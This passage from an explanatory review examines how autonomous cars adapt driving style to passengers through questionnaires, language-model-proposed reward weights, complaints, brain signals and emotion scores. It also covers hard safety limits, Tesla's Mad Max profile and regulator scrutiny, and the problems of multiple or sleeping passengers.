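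A score of 100% shows that the planner follows the answers on the form, but not that it drives the way passengers want. Those answers came from two assumed driver types, one conservative and one aggressive. The form also records only which vehicle is faster, so the same answer applies at every speed. A car covers a 15-metre gap in 2.7 seconds at 20 km/h and in 0.9 seconds at 60 km/h, and few passengers would find that gap equally comfortable at both speeds.

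People may find it easier to say that they are in a hurry than to name a distance. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turn such instructions into reward weights before anyone uses the car. A language model such as GPT-5 receives an instruction and a description of the traffic, then proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and thresholds including a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision. Experts review these proposals, and the driving model then trains on the resulting rewards until it responds to instructions by itself.

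In simulation, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second with aggressive instructions and 6.2 with conservative ones. It successfully completed 67.4% of routes with aggressive instructions and 71.6% with conservative ones, and any collision ended the route. When the researchers kept the weights fixed and varied only the thresholds, the two speeds were almost the same.

The system also estimates each person's long-term style from a written profile of their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. It learned the link between profiles and styles from 30 people's driving in a simulator. A new user needs only a profile, so two people with identical profiles get identical driving, even if only one of them hates being close to trucks.

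Ten evaluators compared the system's driving with recordings of four drivers, two of whom were new to the system. Their average ratings for likeness ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. This is good evidence that the system can imitate people. But the evaluators didn't say whether the drivers would want to be driven that way, or whether someone who says "I'm tired" would like how the car responds.

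### Complaints and signals from the body

A complaint is even easier to give than an instruction. *User-Driven Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested complaints with 20 people, though for choosing routes rather than a driving style. The computer started with equal weights on travel time, scenery and road surface. Participants watched a video of the recommended route and could then complain, for example, that it was too bumpy. After that complaint, the computer searched for new weights that stayed close to the old ones, gave road surface more emphasis and moved the route away from the places they had complained about.

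Over three maps, complaints fell from 20 to 11 to 2. People also watched the other three routes on each map, and the number who ranked the recommended route first rose from 4 to 19. The rankings are stronger evidence than the complaints, which may have fallen because people tired of complaining. But no comparison group kept the original weights, so part of the improvement could come from differences between the maps.

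For driving style, a complaint such as "too close" shows which way to change the weight but not by how much. The passenger also has to sit through the bad driving before complaining, which matters little when the problem is a dull route but more when it is a frightening overtaking manoeuvre.

Brain signals could in principle show a reaction before the passenger says anything. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that sometimes braked suddenly. The brain's electrical activity shows a characteristic peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether the peak would be large, and it was right 82% of the time. They then subtracted the predicted probability of a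 large peak from the reward at each step, so the car learned to avoid situations likely to cause one without anyone wearing electrodes.

In the emergency-braking test, cars trained this way scored 79 out of 100 on average. Cars trained on a reward learned from 2,000 comparisons by three people scored 66, and cars trained without a human signal scored 16. Each average comes from only five training runs, and their results varied widely, so the difference between 79 and 66 may be due to chance.

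This method made the car better at avoiding collisions, but it didn't fit the driving to any one person because the researchers pooled the data from all 20 people. It may also work poorly for passengers. The peak was much smaller when software did the braking and the participant only steered. A passenger doesn't have to react at all, so their peak could be even smaller.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes a car that adapts its driving to one passenger. It learns weights for speed, gentle acceleration and avoiding motion sickness by comparing the average emotion scores of different trips. After 256 simulated trips of up to a minute each, the average emotion score had improved in seven of nine cases.

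One of the two failures involved a simulated passenger called Zoey, who enjoys speed as long as her motion sickness stays below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and is extremely unhappy above that. When she was highly prone to it, the learned weights kept her sickness below 1 in three of the four test trips, but it reached 1.08 in the other. Her average score over the four trips fell from 0.75 to −33. In a weighted sum, enough extra speed can always make up for a little more sickness, so a firm limit, like those in the questionnaire, would suit her better.

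### Limits that the passenger can't change

An autonomous car should not satisfy every passenger preference in full. Suppose a passenger wants the car to follow the truck ahead with a gap of 0.8 seconds instead of 2. At a steady speed, they will arrive only 1.2 seconds earlier, however long the trip, but the car will have far less time to respond when the truck brakes. People in other vehicles share this risk, as do pedestrians in town, and none of them chose the shorter gap.

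The basic solution is to rule out trajectories that break the limits before the passenger's reward ranks the rest, as some planners already do with unsafe trajectories. A passenger who prefers tailgating then gets the shortest gap the limits allow, however much weight their reward gives to a short gap.

Designers build such limits in different ways. In MAVERIC, the neural network outputs a following distance, but a separate controller keeps the actual distance safe. The safety constraints Schrum and colleagues describe don't cover the speed limit, though, and the most aggressive driving styles went far above it. In the questionnaire planner, the space around other vehicles is off limits whatever the passenger answers, so the answers can only add restrictions.

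Fixing the weight on collision risk doesn't fully prevent a planner from trading more of that risk for speed when it is fitted to one passenger. The planner that uses emotion scores assigns half of its objective to collision risk and divides the other half among the passenger's three weights. For a simulated passenger who cares only about speed, the weight on speed rose from 0.33 to as much as 0.98. The weight on collision risk stayed the same, but a given gain in speed could outweigh almost three times as much risk as before.

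The same planner therefore has a safety supervisor, a separate program that checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and replaces the command if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. It replaced the command in 1.6% of the control steps while the car was learning, and the full system had no collisions in almost 3,500 simulated trips. But the emergency routines could exceed the car's normal limits on movement. Sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², which is more than the acceleration of gravity and would probably have terrified a passenger. The intended maximum was 2.2 m/s².

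Drive My Way lets the passenger reduce part of the safety margin, because an aggressive instruction lowers the minimum time to collision. The designers limit how far the language model's proposals can go, and experts check them. The lower threshold alone doesn't seem to explain the extra failures. When only the thresholds varied, success rates were 71.0% under aggressive instructions and 71.1% under conservative ones, so the change in weights is a more likely cause.

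### Driving profiles on sale

Commercial systems usually offer a few presets. Tesla includes several speed profiles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that the driver must watch at all times. In October 2025 it added a profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Tesla had tested a mode with the same name in 2018 and removed it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Because the profile combines higher speeds with more lane changes, it doesn't suit a driver who wants to go faster but hates changing lanes.

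Some drivers soon reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The US regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Shepardson, 2025). Earlier that month, it had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas (Claims Journal, 2025). Its formal request for information in December lists running red lights, entering opposing lanes, using the wrong lane and violations at railway crossings, but not speeding (NHTSA, 2025). The formal investigation therefore focuses on errors that no profile is meant to produce, whereas the profile raises the question of how much risk a customer should be able to choose.

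In July 2026, Tesla removed a setting that let drivers cap how far above the speed limit the car would go, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. The following month, police stopped a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and rejected the driver's explanation that the software was in control.

Speeding complaints have also arisen where no one was shown to have chosen a fast profile. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes a Belgian road-safety group's tests around Brussels, in which the system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the regulator is reviewing a petition covering about 1,000 vehicles. Making the driver responsible doesn't solve the problem in a robotaxi, where the passenger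 isn't driving, so the company has to put the limit into the software.

### Disagreement, changing wants and sleep

These systems all fit the car to one person at a time, but cars often carry several. Suppose one passenger gives progress a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, with the other weights as before. In the truck scene, overtaking is better by 0.30 for the first passenger and worse by 0.10 for the second, so the sum favours overtaking. Multiplying all the second passenger's weights by 4 leaves their rankings unchanged. But overtaking is then worse by 0.40 for them, so the sum favours following.

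Comparisons can't show which scale is right, because strong feelings and careful judgement both make answers consistent. Designers can avoid the problem by using the strictest boundary any passenger has set, such as the longest preferred gap. This seems fair when one passenger is prone to motion sickness, but when passengers differ only in taste, it always favours the most cautious one.

What one person wants can also change within a session. Only 7 of the 20 people in the route experiment stated exactly the same preferences before and after it. One of the others had wanted to avoid long routes, but changed their mind after seeing how noisy and bumpy the alternatives were. The computer should trust this person's newer answer, because it reflects something they learned. But an instruction such as "I'm late for work" applies only to today's trip.

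Drive My Way can handle this difference because it keeps the long-term profile separate from the instruction. In scenes with traffic signs, a conservative instruction slowed the car from 9.1 to 8.5 metres per second for one driver's profile and from 8.9 to 6.7 for another's. The instruction adjusted each driver's usual style, and the car could return to that style on the next trip.

A sleeping passenger provides no useful evidence, but a system can easily count sleep as approval. A system that learns from complaints would count the silence as satisfaction, and one that learns from emotions might attribute the passenger's calm to the driving. If someone usually falls asleep on the way home at night, when the roads are empty and the car goes faster, the system may infer that this person likes speed.

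The car should therefore ignore feedback from when the passenger was asleep, but it still has to choose how to drive while the passenger sleeps. If it keeps the last settings, it could hurry because of an instruction that the passenger would have withdrawn if awake. A gentle default is safer, since a sleeping person can't brace for hard braking or ask the car to slow down. The car can also predict some discomfort without feedback. For example, the motion-sickness model in the emotion-based planner has a setting for passengers whose eyes are closed.
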